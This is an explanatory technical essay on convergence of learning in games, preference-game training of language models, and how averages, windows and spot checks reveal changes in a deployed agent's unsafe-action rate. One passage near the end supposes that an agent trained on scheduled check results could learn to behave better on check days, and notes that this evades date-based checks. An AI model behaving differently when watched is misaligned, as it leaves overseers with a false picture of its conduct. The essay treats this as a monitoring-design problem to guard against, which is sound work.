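When the players take turns, their average policies are close to equilibrium after 1,000 rounds, but the policies in use still swing as widely as before. If the players then stop learning and switch to their average policies, neither can lose much to any opponent. Each agent's later records all come from one fixed policy, so the long-run mean of those records describes the deployed agent. This approach suits poker because self-play training can finish before the match begins.

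A frozen equilibrium policy needs no update when an opponent changes tactics within the game, because its guarantee covers every policy the opponent could use. The frozen policy gives no protection against tactics that are not in the game, such as a new type of fraud.

The average policy is hard to compute for a large neural network. Averaging the weights of two networks does not in general average the probabilities they give to actions, so the exact average requires every past model. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, rule this out for language models because storing and running them all would take too much space and time.

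### Reacting to a forecast

If the players move at the same time, each responds to the opponent's last policy, and every step takes the pair slightly further from equilibrium. An extragradient update begins with a trial step,

$$\tilde x=x-\eta y,\qquad \tilde y=y+\eta x,$$

and then steps again from the original point, this time in response to the opponent's trial policy:

$$x'=x-\eta\tilde y=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta\tilde x=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x .$$

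The terms in $\eta$ move the pair around the circle as before, and the factors $1-\eta^2$ pull it inward. Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is less than one. Without the trial step, the multiplier was $1+\eta^2$.

An optimistic update has nearly the same effect but needs no trial step. Each player assumes that the opponent's next change will equal its last one, so the forecast of $y_{t+1}$ is $y_t+(y_t-y_{t-1})$, and the updates become

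$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

Each round counts the latest feedback twice and subtracts the extra copy that the previous round added. In the long run, each round multiplies the squared distance by $\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\right)$, which is 0.990 here, almost exactly the same as for extragradient.

| Round | Taking turns, no forecast | Simultaneous, no forecast | Extragradient | Optimistic |
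|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | about 0.4 | 0.5 or more | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 500 | about 0.4 | 0.5 or more | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | about 0.4 | 0.5 or more | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |

The numbers are distances from equilibrium. The players who use forecasts still circle the equilibrium about once every 62 rounds, and after 100 rounds their probability of playing heads swings between roughly 26% and 74%. Smaller steps make convergence much slower, because its rate depends on the square of the step size. Cutting the distance to a tenth takes about 460 rounds with $\eta=0.1$ and about 46,000 with $\eta=0.01$.

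Matching pennies is an easy case. Cai, Luo and colleagues report that, across all two-player zero-sum games with a given number of actions, the gap of the current policies falls as $1/\sqrt T$ under both the extragradient method and optimistic gradient descent. They also report that neither method can guarantee a faster rate across all these games. Adding to each step a pull towards the starting point that fades over time improves the rate to $1/T$, the best possible for methods of this kind.

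### Pulling towards a reference policy

Regularization stops the cycle by adding a pull towards a fixed reference policy. Suppose that in pennies the reference is the starting point, and that each simultaneous update also moves the player a fraction $\eta\alpha$ of the way back to it:

$$x'=x-\eta y-\eta\alpha(x-0.4),\qquad y'=y+\eta x-\eta\alpha y .$$

If $\alpha$ is large enough relative to $\eta$, the players spiral into a resting point, but it is no longer the equilibrium. Setting $x'=x$ and $y'=y$ gives

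$$x=\frac{0.4\,\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2},\qquad y=\frac{0.4\,\alpha}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the players end at 50.4% and 54.0% heads, where the duality gap is 0.09. They approach that point by 0.5% of the remaining distance per round. With $\alpha=0.5$ they approach nine times as fast, but they end at 58% and 66%, with a gap of 0.48. A stronger pull buys speed with a larger permanent error. (A reference of exactly 50:50 would cause no error, but choosing it would require knowing the equilibrium in advance.)

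Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, remove the error by moving the reference. Once the policy has settled, they make the resting point the new reference and start again. They prove that each repetition brings the resting point closer to the true equilibrium. In pennies with $\alpha=0.1$, each repetition cuts the distance to about a tenth, so it falls from 0.04 to 0.004.

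Another option is to choose a pull weak enough that its error is acceptable. The gap falls below $\varepsilon$ if the strength is set in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and an extragradient method runs for roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ rounds. This requires fixing the length of the run in advance, and the guarantee covers only the final round. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that this type of guarantee can be obtained trivially by running any no-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds and playing its average in round $T$. If the learner is in service throughout, people also encounter the policies of the other $T-1$ rounds, which neither guarantee covers. Letting the pull fade gradually gives a bound for every round, but the known bound falls only as $T^{-1/4}$.

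### Playing the running average

Cai, Luo and colleagues avoid both the permanent error and the fixed run length with a wrapper that they call A2L, for "average to last". It works with any learning algorithm. In round $t$, each agent does the following:

1. It gets a proposed policy $x^t$ from the algorithm inside the wrapper.
2. It plays the average of all proposals so far, $\bar x^t=\frac1t\sum_{k\le t}x^k$.
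3. It observes $\bar u^t$, the payoff that each action would have earned against the other agents' averages.
4. It computes $u^t=t\,\bar u^t-\sum_{k<t}u^k$ and gives this to the inner algorithm as feedback.

The last step recovers the feedback that the proposals would have produced if everyone had played them. Payoffs are linear in the opponents' policies, so the feedback on an average of policies is the average of the feedback on each. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies proposes 50% heads and then 54%. It plays the averages so far, 50% and then 52%, so the observed leans toward heads are 0 and 0.02. The formula gives $2\times0.02-0=0.04$, which is the lean of the second proposal. The inner algorithm therefore makes exactly the proposals it would have made without the wrapper. The agents play only the averages of these proposals, even if the proposals themselves cycle forever.

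With optimistic multiplicative weights inside the wrapper, the gap in every round $T$ is at most proportional to $(\log d)/T$, where $d$ is the largest number of actions any player has. In a two-player game with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, this means neither player can gain more than about 0.003 by deviating after 1,000 rounds. The bounds for earlier methods with the rate $1/T$ depended polynomially on $d$, but here going from 10 actions to 1,000 only triples the bound. Dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action in each round, grows only as $\log d\,\log T$.

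These rates assume that the agent learns what every action would have earned. Usually it sees only the payoff of the action it took, so it has to estimate the rest, and multiplying by $t$ in the last step also multiplies any error. Cai, Luo and colleagues keep the error small by holding the $t$-th average fixed for about $t^4$ rounds and choosing actions at random in a fraction $1/t$ of them. Each action then gets about $t^3$ trials, which reduces the error in $\bar u^t$ to about $t^{-3/2}$ and the error in $u^t$ to about $t^{-1/2}$, small enough for the proof. The $t$-th average has a gap of about $1/t$ but takes about $t^5$ rounds to reach, so the gap falls as $T^{-1/5}$, and halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. The best earlier rates were $T^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $T^{-1/6}$ in expectation.

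All agents have to use the wrapper, because the recovered feedback is wrong if an opponent does not play its running average. Cai, Luo and colleagues suggest that an agent track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if it exceeds what is possible when everyone follows the method.

The averages also limit how fast the policy can change. Subtracting consecutive averages gives

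$$\bar x^t-\bar x^{t-1}=\frac{x^t-\bar x^{t-1}}{t},$$

so no action's probability can move by more than $1/t$ in a round. After 1,000 rounds that is a tenth of a percentage point. This is convenient for monitoring: at round 10,000, the last 100 rounds of records come from policies that differ by at most about one percentage point on any action.

The same limit makes the agent slow to adapt. Suppose the inner algorithm has proposed action A for 1,000 rounds when conditions change and B becomes the better choice. The inner algorithm may react at once, because the formula in the last step adds a one-off correction that re-scores all earlier rounds at the new payoffs. But even if it proposes only B from then on, the agent will not play B half the time until 1,000 rounds after the change, or 90% of the time until 9,000 rounds after it. An agent that had already run for 10,000 rounds would take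 ten times as long.

Small steps in each round can still add up to a large change over time, because the sum of $1/t$ over all rounds has no upper limit. In Shapley's game, even the averages keep moving under fictitious play. Agents that used the wrapper around fictitious play would play those moving averages, so their current policies would go through cycles that keep getting longer. The wrapper makes the current policy behave like the average, so it helps only in games where the average converges.

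### Three kinds of convergence

A claim that a method's "iterates converge" can mean three things. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, define them by the quantity that has to become small as $T$ grows:

- last-iterate: the gap in round $T$ itself;
- random-iterate: the mean of the gaps in rounds 1 to $T$;
- best-iterate: the smallest gap in any round up to $T$.

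If an agent's gap is 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, its best-iterate gap is 0, its random-iterate gap is about a half, and its last iterate does not converge. Random-iterate convergence differs from convergence of the average policy. In matching pennies without forecasts, the gap of the average policy goes to zero, but the mean of the per-round gaps stays above 0.8.

For optimistic gradient descent, all three kinds of gap shrink at the same rate. Optimistic multiplicative weights, one of the best algorithms by regret, turned out to behave differently. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, studied it on a game in which the first player's losses, which are the second player's gains, are

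$$A_\delta=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12+\delta&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the first player uses action 1 in 99.0% of rounds at equilibrium, and the second in 49.5%. Both start at 50:50, and play then goes through three stages.

At first the second player earns more from action 2 and moves towards it. Action 1 then becomes much better for the first player, who soon uses it almost always. The second player now earns more from its own action 1, but by at most $\delta$ per round, so it needs about $1/\delta$ rounds to drift back to its equilibrium share. During those rounds, action 1 extends its lead in the first player's running totals. When the second player reaches its equilibrium share, the first player should return to using action 2 one time in a hundred, but the accumulated lead takes about $1/\delta$ further rounds to disappear. Meanwhile the second player overshoots,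 and the gap rises to a level that does not depend on $\delta$.

The players thus reach a constant gap after about $1/\delta$ rounds, however small $\delta$ is. In simulations with $\delta=0.01$, the first player's chance of using action 2 fell below $e^{-50}$, and Cai, Kroer and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it. The algorithm does converge in each such game, but knowing the number of actions is not enough to predict how long that takes. Their proof covers fixed step sizes, and they expect shrinking steps to have the same problem.

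Cai, Farina and colleagues showed that bad rounds come in blocks of about $1/\delta$, each with a constant gap, which matter more to an operator than a single bad round would. The first block starts after at most about $\frac1\delta\log\frac1\delta$ rounds, so when it ends it makes up about $1/\log(1/\delta)$ of all play. Since one can choose $\delta$ to suit any $T$, no bound on the mean gap that holds across games can fall faster than $1/\log T$. However, in two-action games where the equilibrium uses every action, the smallest gap so far falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$. A test run in a good round would therefore be weak evidence about the rounds around it.

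### Why forgetting helps

Optimistic multiplicative weights has trouble in this game because it computes its policy from the sum of all past feedback. An action's lead in that sum can keep growing after its probability is already close to 100%, and later feedback must cancel that extra lead before the policy changes much. Optimistic gradient descent instead starts each step from a recent policy. When a step would take a probability above 100%, the algorithm cuts it back to 100% and discards the excess, so it can respond as soon as the feedback changes.

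Results in poker are consistent with this. Cai, Kroer and colleagues note that the regret matching algorithm performs much worse on large card games than its variant regret matching⁺, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Regret matching belongs to the family that sums all past feedback, while regret matching⁺ corresponds to gradient descent.

The paper's title is too strong as a general rule, because the running-average wrapper discards nothing and still has one of the best last-iterate rates known. The lower bound applies to a family of optimistic algorithms that choose each policy directly from running totals. The wrapper uses the totals only to make proposals, and the average of these proposals converges because regret is low. The drawback is that the wrapper adapts slowly when the game changes.

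| Method | Bound on the current gap, by number of rounds $T$ | Rounds covered | Extra rounds to cut the bound to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | $1/\sqrt T$ | Every round | 100 times |
| The same, with a fading pull to the start | $1/T$ | Every round | 10 times |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | None that holds across games | – | Depends on the game |
| Extragradient with a fixed pull, tuned to $T$ | $\log T/T$ | Final round only | Slightly over 10 times |
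| Pull to a reference that fades over time | $T^{-1/4}$ | Every round | 10,000 times |
| Running average (A2L) | $1/T$ | Every round | 10 times |
| Running average, own payoff only | $T^{-1/5}$ | Every round | 100,000 times |

### A guarantee for a single learner

A learner with no opponent can also have good long-run statistics and a bad current policy, because it has to explore. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of its choice. Its regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the best action's average reward and that of the action it chose. Suppose a learner plays the best action except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it plays the worst action, whose average reward is one point lower. Its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt T$, as good as the standard guarantees, but it still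 plays the worst action in round 1,000,000 and infinitely often after that.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, give clinical trials as a case where this is unacceptable, since later patients should receive better treatments as data accumulate. An earlier standard, uniform-PAC, limits how many times the learner may fall short by more than any given amount. It rules out the pattern above, but it does not say when the permitted failures occur, and one could still come in round 1,000,000. The uniform last-iterate guarantee puts a limit on each round:

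$$\Pr\left[\Delta_t\le F(p,t)\ \text{for all }t\right]\ge 1-p,$$

where $p$ is the permitted chance of failure and $F$ falls as a power of $t$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible rate is about $1/\sqrt t$. Adding up that bound over $T$ rounds gives regret of about $\sqrt T$, so a learner that meets it also has near-optimal regret.

Upper-confidence methods, among the most common for bandits, fail this test. They add a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average reward so far and play the action with the highest total. A typical bonus is

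$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2t^2/p)}{N_a}},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has tried action $a$. If it stops trying an action, $N_a$ stays fixed while the logarithm keeps growing, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough to make the learner try the action again.

Suppose one of two treatments works half a point worse than the other and $p=0.05$. The learner retries the worse treatment whenever its bonus reaches about 0.5, which implies about 125 trials in the first million rounds. The round number of each retry is about 13% higher than that of the last, so after a retry at round 1,000,000 the next comes roughly 130,000 rounds later. The retries have a negligible effect on regret, but they never stop. A refined method, lil'UCB, replaces $\log t$ in the bonus with a term that depends only on $N_a$. Liu and colleagues prove that its worst late shortfalls still shrink no faster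 than about $t^{-1/4}$, and leave open whether it meets the guarantee at a slower rate.

The current policy does converge in elimination methods. They keep a list of candidate actions, try each often enough to compare them, and permanently drop any that is clearly worse than the best. Every action still on the list in round $t$ is then within about $\sqrt{K\log(Kt/p)/t}$ of the best. This guarantee is weak in early rounds, when the bound is still large. It can also fail with probability up to $p$, and a learner that wrongly drops the best action never tries it again. Liu and colleagues also note that upper-confidence methods typically have lower regret at first, and that elimination does better only later.

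Permanently eliminating a treatment is safe only if conditions stay the same. If the worse treatment improves in round 500,000, the upper-confidence learner will eventually detect the change when it retries that treatment, but the elimination learner won't because it never retries. An operator who expects conditions to change has to accept some late exploration.

Tasks with several steps are harder. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm with the $1/\sqrt t$ rate, but it lists every deterministic policy and eliminates the bad ones. Even a task with five states, five actions and five steps has $5^{25}$ such policies (about $3\times10^{17}$), so the guarantee is achievable in principle, but the algorithm is impractical.

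### Language models trained on a preference game

Standard training from human feedback gives each response a score, which implies that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A population can break this rule even if each member is consistent. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

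Zhou and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues (2023) with the alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. Two copies of the model answer the same prompt, and each copy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. At equilibrium, the model wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, it would give each answer a third of the time, because the majority preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play has the usual problem here, because its average converges while the actual model circles the equilibrium.

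The current policy of Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' method, converges, but to the equilibrium of a game with a pull towards a reference model. Later methods are designed to reach the equilibrium of the original game. Magnetic Preference Optimization moves the reference model, as described above. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines a pull with a trial step. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses optimistic multiplicative weights without a pull. The table gives Chen and colleagues' figures for how many updates each method needs to bring the gap in the original game below $\varepsilon$.

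| Method | Policy the rate applies to | Updates needed grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play (mirror descent) | Average | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Current | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| EGPO | Current | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Current | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

The rate in the last row is consistent with the lower bound for the same algorithm because it begins only after a delay that depends on the game. The bound on the delay grows with the sixth power of $1/q$, where $q$ is the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any response. The proof also requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. By a lemma in the same paper, this implies that every response wins exactly half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. For a language model, that would have to include random gibberish.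 The result is informative about small games with closely matched options, but its assumption is implausible for open-ended text.

EGPO does not make this assumption, but reducing one of its errors increases another. Zhou and colleagues show that noisy feedback leaves an error proportional to $\sigma^2/(\eta\beta^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, $\eta$ the step size and $\beta$ the strength of the pull. Halving $\beta$ brings the target closer to the original equilibrium but quadruples the bound on the noise error.

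Chen and colleagues tested these methods on random preference games, with 10 actions for policies stored as a table and 100 for policies computed by a neural network. Optimistic multiplicative weights had the smallest gap in both settings. The regularized methods levelled off at a gap set by their pull. Three other methods, including Magnetic Preference Optimization, never converged. Each of their updates requires solving a separate training problem, and the experiment used ten steps to approximate the solution. More steps might have helped, but these methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the others. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat the test on a large language model.

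Tests on language models usually measure win rates instead of the gap. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports runs from 2024 with Direct Nash Optimization, whose theoretical guarantee covers a random draw from all the models produced in training. The practical version keeps one selected model, which the guarantee does not cover. After three iterations, win rates against GPT-4o, adjusted for response length, rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 6.8% to 18.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. With open models as raters in place of GPT-4o, the gains were 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

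Each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4o also supplied example answers for training, rated the responses and judged the final test, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output. A larger problem for assessing convergence is that a win rate against one opponent does not measure the duality gap. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows paper beats rock every time but always loses to scissors. Similarly, according to Tsai and colleagues, a program that gave the same specially crafted answer to every prompt reached a win rate of 86.5% on the benchmark itself. Estimating the gap would require training an opponent specifically to beat the model. Three iterations are also too few to show whether a model cycles.

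*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that models trained online on such a game need explicit exploration. If that training continued in deployment, some users would receive answers chosen to gather information. The uniform last-iterate guarantee restricts this practice.

### What the theorems assume

Most of the convergence results above concern zero-sum games in which every agent uses the same method. An operator controls its own agent's updates but not those of a fraudster or a competitor. Against an opponent that uses a different method, an optimistic learner keeps at most its ordinary regret guarantee, which does not rule out cycling.

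The running-average wrapper also requires payoffs that are linear in the policies. Extragradient and optimistic gradient methods work more widely, for any problem in which the minimising side's objective is convex and the maximising side's is concave. Neither condition holds for a neural network. Training changes the network's weights, and even if the payoff is linear in the probabilities of its responses, those probabilities depend on the weights in a complicated way. The wrapper would also have to run an average of all past networks, which brings back the storage problem.

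Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse updates to the weights directly and state that convergence to the equilibrium cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions. Their proof requires, among other things, that the slope of the objective is steep whenever the policy is far from optimal, so that training cannot stall at a bad policy. This condition holds for a table of probabilities if the algorithm keeps them away from zero, and for some restricted classes of network, with an error that depends on what the network can represent. Simple self-play also needs a strong enough pull towards the reference model, but adding a second pull, towards the model's own recent past, removes that requirement. The practical version, Nash Prox, approximates the second pull with a moving average, and Tiapkin and colleagues report competitive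 results on language models.

All the rates also assume that the game or task stays fixed, so $T$ in effect counts rounds since the last change. If a provider changes an agent's tools every month, a bound that becomes useful after a year of rounds never applies. A policy that does converge reaches the optimum or equilibrium of the payoffs its developers specified. If those payoffs leave out a type of harm, the agent can settle on a policy that keeps causing it.

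## How averages, windows and spot checks respond to a changing policy

An operator who cannot count on the policy settling has to monitor it, and how soon a change becomes visible depends on how the dashboard summarises the record. The all-time mean, the rolling window and the exponentially weighted mean are all what engineers call filters, which are fixed rules that turn one series of readings into another. An operator can therefore calculate in advance what each will show when the policy changes. The calculations below assume that each day's reading equals the agent's true rate of unsafe actions. Real readings are noisy, and the next section covers that noise.

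### A sudden change

Suppose an agent has run for $T$ days at an unsafe rate of $p_0$ when an update raises the rate to $p_1$. After $d$ more days, the all-time mean is $(Tp_0+dp_1)/(T+d)$. If the dashboard raises an alarm at $\theta$, setting the mean equal to $\theta$ and solving for $d$ gives the delay:

$$d=\frac{T(\theta-p_0)}{p_1-\theta}.$$

With 900 days at 0.1%, a jump to 1% and an alarm at 0.2%, the delay is 112.5 days, so the alarm comes on day 113. By then, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will have taken about 1,130 unsafe ones since the jump. The delay is proportional to $T$, so a longer clean record makes the alarm slower. With only 90 days of history, the alarm would have come on day 12.

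A window of $w$ days mixes old and new readings until the new ones fill it, so it reaches the alarm level after $w(\theta-p_0)/(p_1-p_0)$ days. For a 30-day window that is day 4. The exponentially weighted mean stands at $p_1-(p_1-p_0)(1-r)^d$ after $d$ days, so its delay is

$$d=\ln\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1-\theta}\Big/\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

With $r=2/31$, the exponentially weighted moving average has a memory similar to the window's, because the average age of the readings, weighted by their influence, is 14.5 days in both. It raises the alarm on day 2 because it gives the newest reading about twice as much weight as the window does.

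For a small change, the order reverses and the window responds faster than the weighted mean. If the rate rises only to 0.21%, the window needs 28 days and the weighted mean needs 36, because the window has dropped every old reading after 30 days, while the weighted mean never drops any completely. The all-time mean needs 9,000 days, or almost 25 years.

Old readings also keep the averages high after a fault is fixed. Suppose the rate jumps to 1% and the operator fixes the agent after 200 days, which returns the rate to 0.1%. The window average falls below the 0.2% alarm level 27 days after the fix, the weighted mean after 33 days and the all-time mean after about 700 days. Until then, the all-time mean cannot trigger an alarm for a new fault because it is already above that level.

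### A steady drift

If the rate rises by $g$ every day, the reading from $k$ days ago is $u_T-gk$, and the window shows

$$\frac1w\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}(u_T-gk)=u_T-g\,\frac{w-1}{2}.$$

A 30-day window shows the rate from 14.5 days ago, however long the drift has lasted. The weighted mean's lag eventually settles at $(1-r)/r$ days, which is also 14.5 here.

The all-time mean falls further and further behind. If the drift began on the first day, its lag is $(T-1)/2$ days, so it shows only half of the change so far. If $T$ steady days came first, the lag after $d$ days of drift is

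$$d-\frac{d(d+1)}{2(T+d)}.$$

This grows by nearly a day per day at first and by about half a day per day much later. The table adds a drift of 0.01 percentage points a day to the earlier examples. All three cases start with 900 days at 0.1%.

| Day on which the reading reaches 0.2% | Jump to 1% | Jump to 0.21% | Rise of 0.01 points a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Exponentially weighted mean, $r=2/31$ | 2 | 36 | 21 |
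| 30-day window | 4 | 28 | 24 |
| All-time mean | 113 | 9,000 | 144 |

When the all-time mean finally raises the alarm about the drift, the true rate is 1.54%.

Because a window's lag depends only on its length, you can measure the speed of a drift by comparing two windows. A 7-day window lags by 3 days and a 30-day window by 14.5, so once both are full, dividing the difference between their averages by 11.5 gives the drift per day.

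### A cycle

Let the rate swing around a mean $m$ with amplitude $A$ and period $P$, so that $u(t)=m+A\sin(2\pi t/P)$. Averaging this over the last $w$ days gives

$$\frac1w\int_{t-w}^{t}u(s)\,ds=m+A\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi w/P)}{\pi w/P}\cdot\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi(t-w/2)}{P}\right).$$

A window of length $w$ doesn't change the mean of a cycle with period $P$, but it delays the cycle by $w/2$ and multiplies its amplitude by $\sin(\pi w/P)/(\pi w/P)$. For an agent whose rate swings between 0% and 2% every week, this factor is zero with a 7-day window, so the chart shows a flat 1%. With a 30-day window, the swing is about ±0.06 percentage points. *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing*, gives the exact formula for discrete readings, which has $w\sin(\pi/P)$ in the denominator instead of $\pi w/P$. With daily readings, this changes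 the 30-day factor only from 0.058 to 0.060.

A longer window can show more of a cycle than a shorter one. With the same weekly cycle, the 7-day mean stays flat, but a 10-day mean varies by ±0.22 points because its window contains one full cycle plus part of another. Any window that contains only whole cycles averages them out, whatever their shape, which is why the two-week mean was flat for the agent with the alternating weeks. The exponentially weighted mean doesn't fully remove a cycle of any period. With $r=2/31$, it varies by ±0.08 points over the weekly cycle. After 900 days, the weekly cycle shifts the all-time mean by at most 0.0025 points.

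Slower cycles still show up in the average, but late. If the rate swings between 0% and 2% over a 40-day cycle, a 30-day window keeps 30% of the swing and delays it by 15 days, or three-eighths of a cycle. When the agent is at its worst, the chart shows about 0.8%, below the long-run mean of 1%, so an operator watching it would relax at the wrong time. With a yearly cycle, the same window keeps 99% of the swing and is only about two weeks late.

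According to the textbook, the moving average is the best filter for reducing random noise while keeping a sharp response to sudden changes, but the worst for separating fast cycles from slow ones. Applying the average twice squares the attenuation factor and doubles the lag. In a 30-day window, this would reduce the weekly swing to less than 0.004 points.

### Spot checks and false cycles

A spot check tests the agent at one moment, so it has no lag. But checks on a regular schedule can miss a cycle. If the agent with the weekly cycle is tested every Monday, every test falls at the same point in the cycle. The results may be 0% every time or 2% every time, and in either case they show no change.

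A check every 8 days falls one day later in the cycle each time. Starting from the middle of the cycle, the results are 1%, 1.78%, 1.97%, 1.43%, 0.57%, 0.03% and 0.22%, and 1% again on day 56. These results look like a smooth 56-day cycle, which does not exist. Someone who saw only the third to sixth results would conclude that the agent had become almost perfectly safe in 24 days.

Engineers call this aliasing. Between checks $S$ days apart, the cycle makes $S/P$ turns, but the readings reveal only how far this is from a whole number. If $n$ is the whole number nearest to $S/P$, the apparent period is

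$$\frac{1}{\left|\,1/P-n/S\,\right|}.$$

If behaviour repeats every $P=7$ days and is checked every $S=8$ days, the checks show a false cycle of 56 days. Checks every 6 days would show a false cycle of 42 days. Avoiding aliasing requires more than two checks per cycle, so the operator needs to know how fast the fastest cycle might be.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for cycles in the performance of a language model that should not have been changing. They gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The mean score was 0.632 out of 1, with no significant trend, and the weekly averages barely changed. But a frequency analysis found six statistically significant cycles, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Combined, the cycles explained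 20% of the variance and could move the score by 0.139 from lowest to highest. They suggest that providers may save computation at busy times in ways that lower quality, but they did not test this explanation.

The evidence for the cycles is weaker than it looks. The test gave each of 88 frequencies a 5% chance of passing by luck, so about four would pass even if the data were pure noise. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so means of ten answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.082 by chance alone. The published figures imply that the actual means had a standard deviation of about 0.083, which leaves almost no variation for real cycles of the reported size to explain. Checks every three hours also cannot identify cycles shorter than six hours, so a 4-hour cycle would have appeared as a 12-hour one.

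Their advice on sampling is still sound. They recommend spacing measurements evenly over one or more whole weeks, at least daily and ideally hourly, because a study run only on weekday mornings could mistake the model's performance then for its average. *GardenBench* (2026) is closer to this practice, testing deployed models daily on the same tasks. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's accuracy varied slightly from day to day. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were among the steadier models, and two DeepSeek V4 models varied the most. Fifteen days are too few to distinguish a weekly cycle from chance variation, but a weekly check would have included only two or three of these readings.

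### Random check times

Checks made at random moments will eventually sample every phase of a cycle. The agent with the weekly cycle is above 1.5% for a third of the time. The probability that ten independent random checks all miss that third is $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%, whereas checks made every Monday might always miss it.

In theory, random timing also removes the false cycles. With a fixed gap $S$, two cycles give identical readings if they differ by a whole number of turns per gap. *Effect of inter-sample spacing constraint on spectrum estimation with irregular sampling* (2010) describes Shapiro and Silverman's classic result for independent random gaps. A long enough record can tell all cycles apart if the average of $e^{i\omega G}$ over the random gap $G$ takes a different value at every angular frequency $\omega$. A fixed gap fails this test because $e^{i\omega S}$ repeats whenever $\omega$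 rises by $2\pi/S$. Exponentially distributed gaps with mean $S$ pass it because the average is then $1/(1-i\omega S)$, which never repeats. Checks with such gaps form a Poisson process, so knowing the time since the last check doesn't help predict when the next will come.

Random sampling does not fully eliminate aliasing in a finite record. In practice it smears the aliasing out, as *A Survey of Wideband Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2020) notes. On a dashboard, the false 56-day cycle would become scatter. Random sampling can also make an average less precise. Seven checks 8 days apart cover every day of the weekly cycle and average exactly 1%, while the average of seven random checks would typically be off by about 0.27 percentage points.

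Unpredictable check times also help when the party being inspected can react to the schedule. US air-quality monitors under the Clean Air Act have often taken readings on a published schedule of one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data for the monitored areas and found significantly worse air on days without a reading. Polluters cut emissions briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

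A learning agent could acquire a similar pattern without planning to if the results of scheduled checks feed into its training and it can tell the date. Checking at random times would stop the agent from using the date to predict checks, but it would not help if the agent could recognise a check from its content.

### When a snapshot is the worse guide

A spot check measures how the agent behaves now. Operators usually also want to predict how it will behave next week, and a long average can be a better predictor than a perfect measurement of the current policy. If the agent with the weekly cycle is checked on its worst day, the result is 2%, but next week's mean will be 1%, the same as the 7-day window's average. In the example with alternating weeks, a check in a safe week gives a forecast of 0% for the following week, when the rate will be 2%. The long-run mean of 1% is off by half as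 much.

One can state exactly when the snapshot wins. Let $x$ be the current deviation from the long-run mean and $y$ the deviation at the future moment of interest. Suppose that both have variance $\sigma^2$ and that their correlation is $\rho$. Forecasting $y$ with the snapshot gives a mean squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-x)^2\right]=2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

while forecasting with the long-run mean gives $\sigma^2$. The snapshot is better only if $\rho$ exceeds one half. For a smooth cycle, $\rho$ is $\cos(2\pi h/P)$ at a distance of $h$ days, so the snapshot wins for up to a sixth of a cycle ahead, and again near the same phase of later cycles. In a weekly cycle that is about 28 hours. In matching pennies with turn-taking, where a cycle took 63 rounds, it is about 10 rounds.

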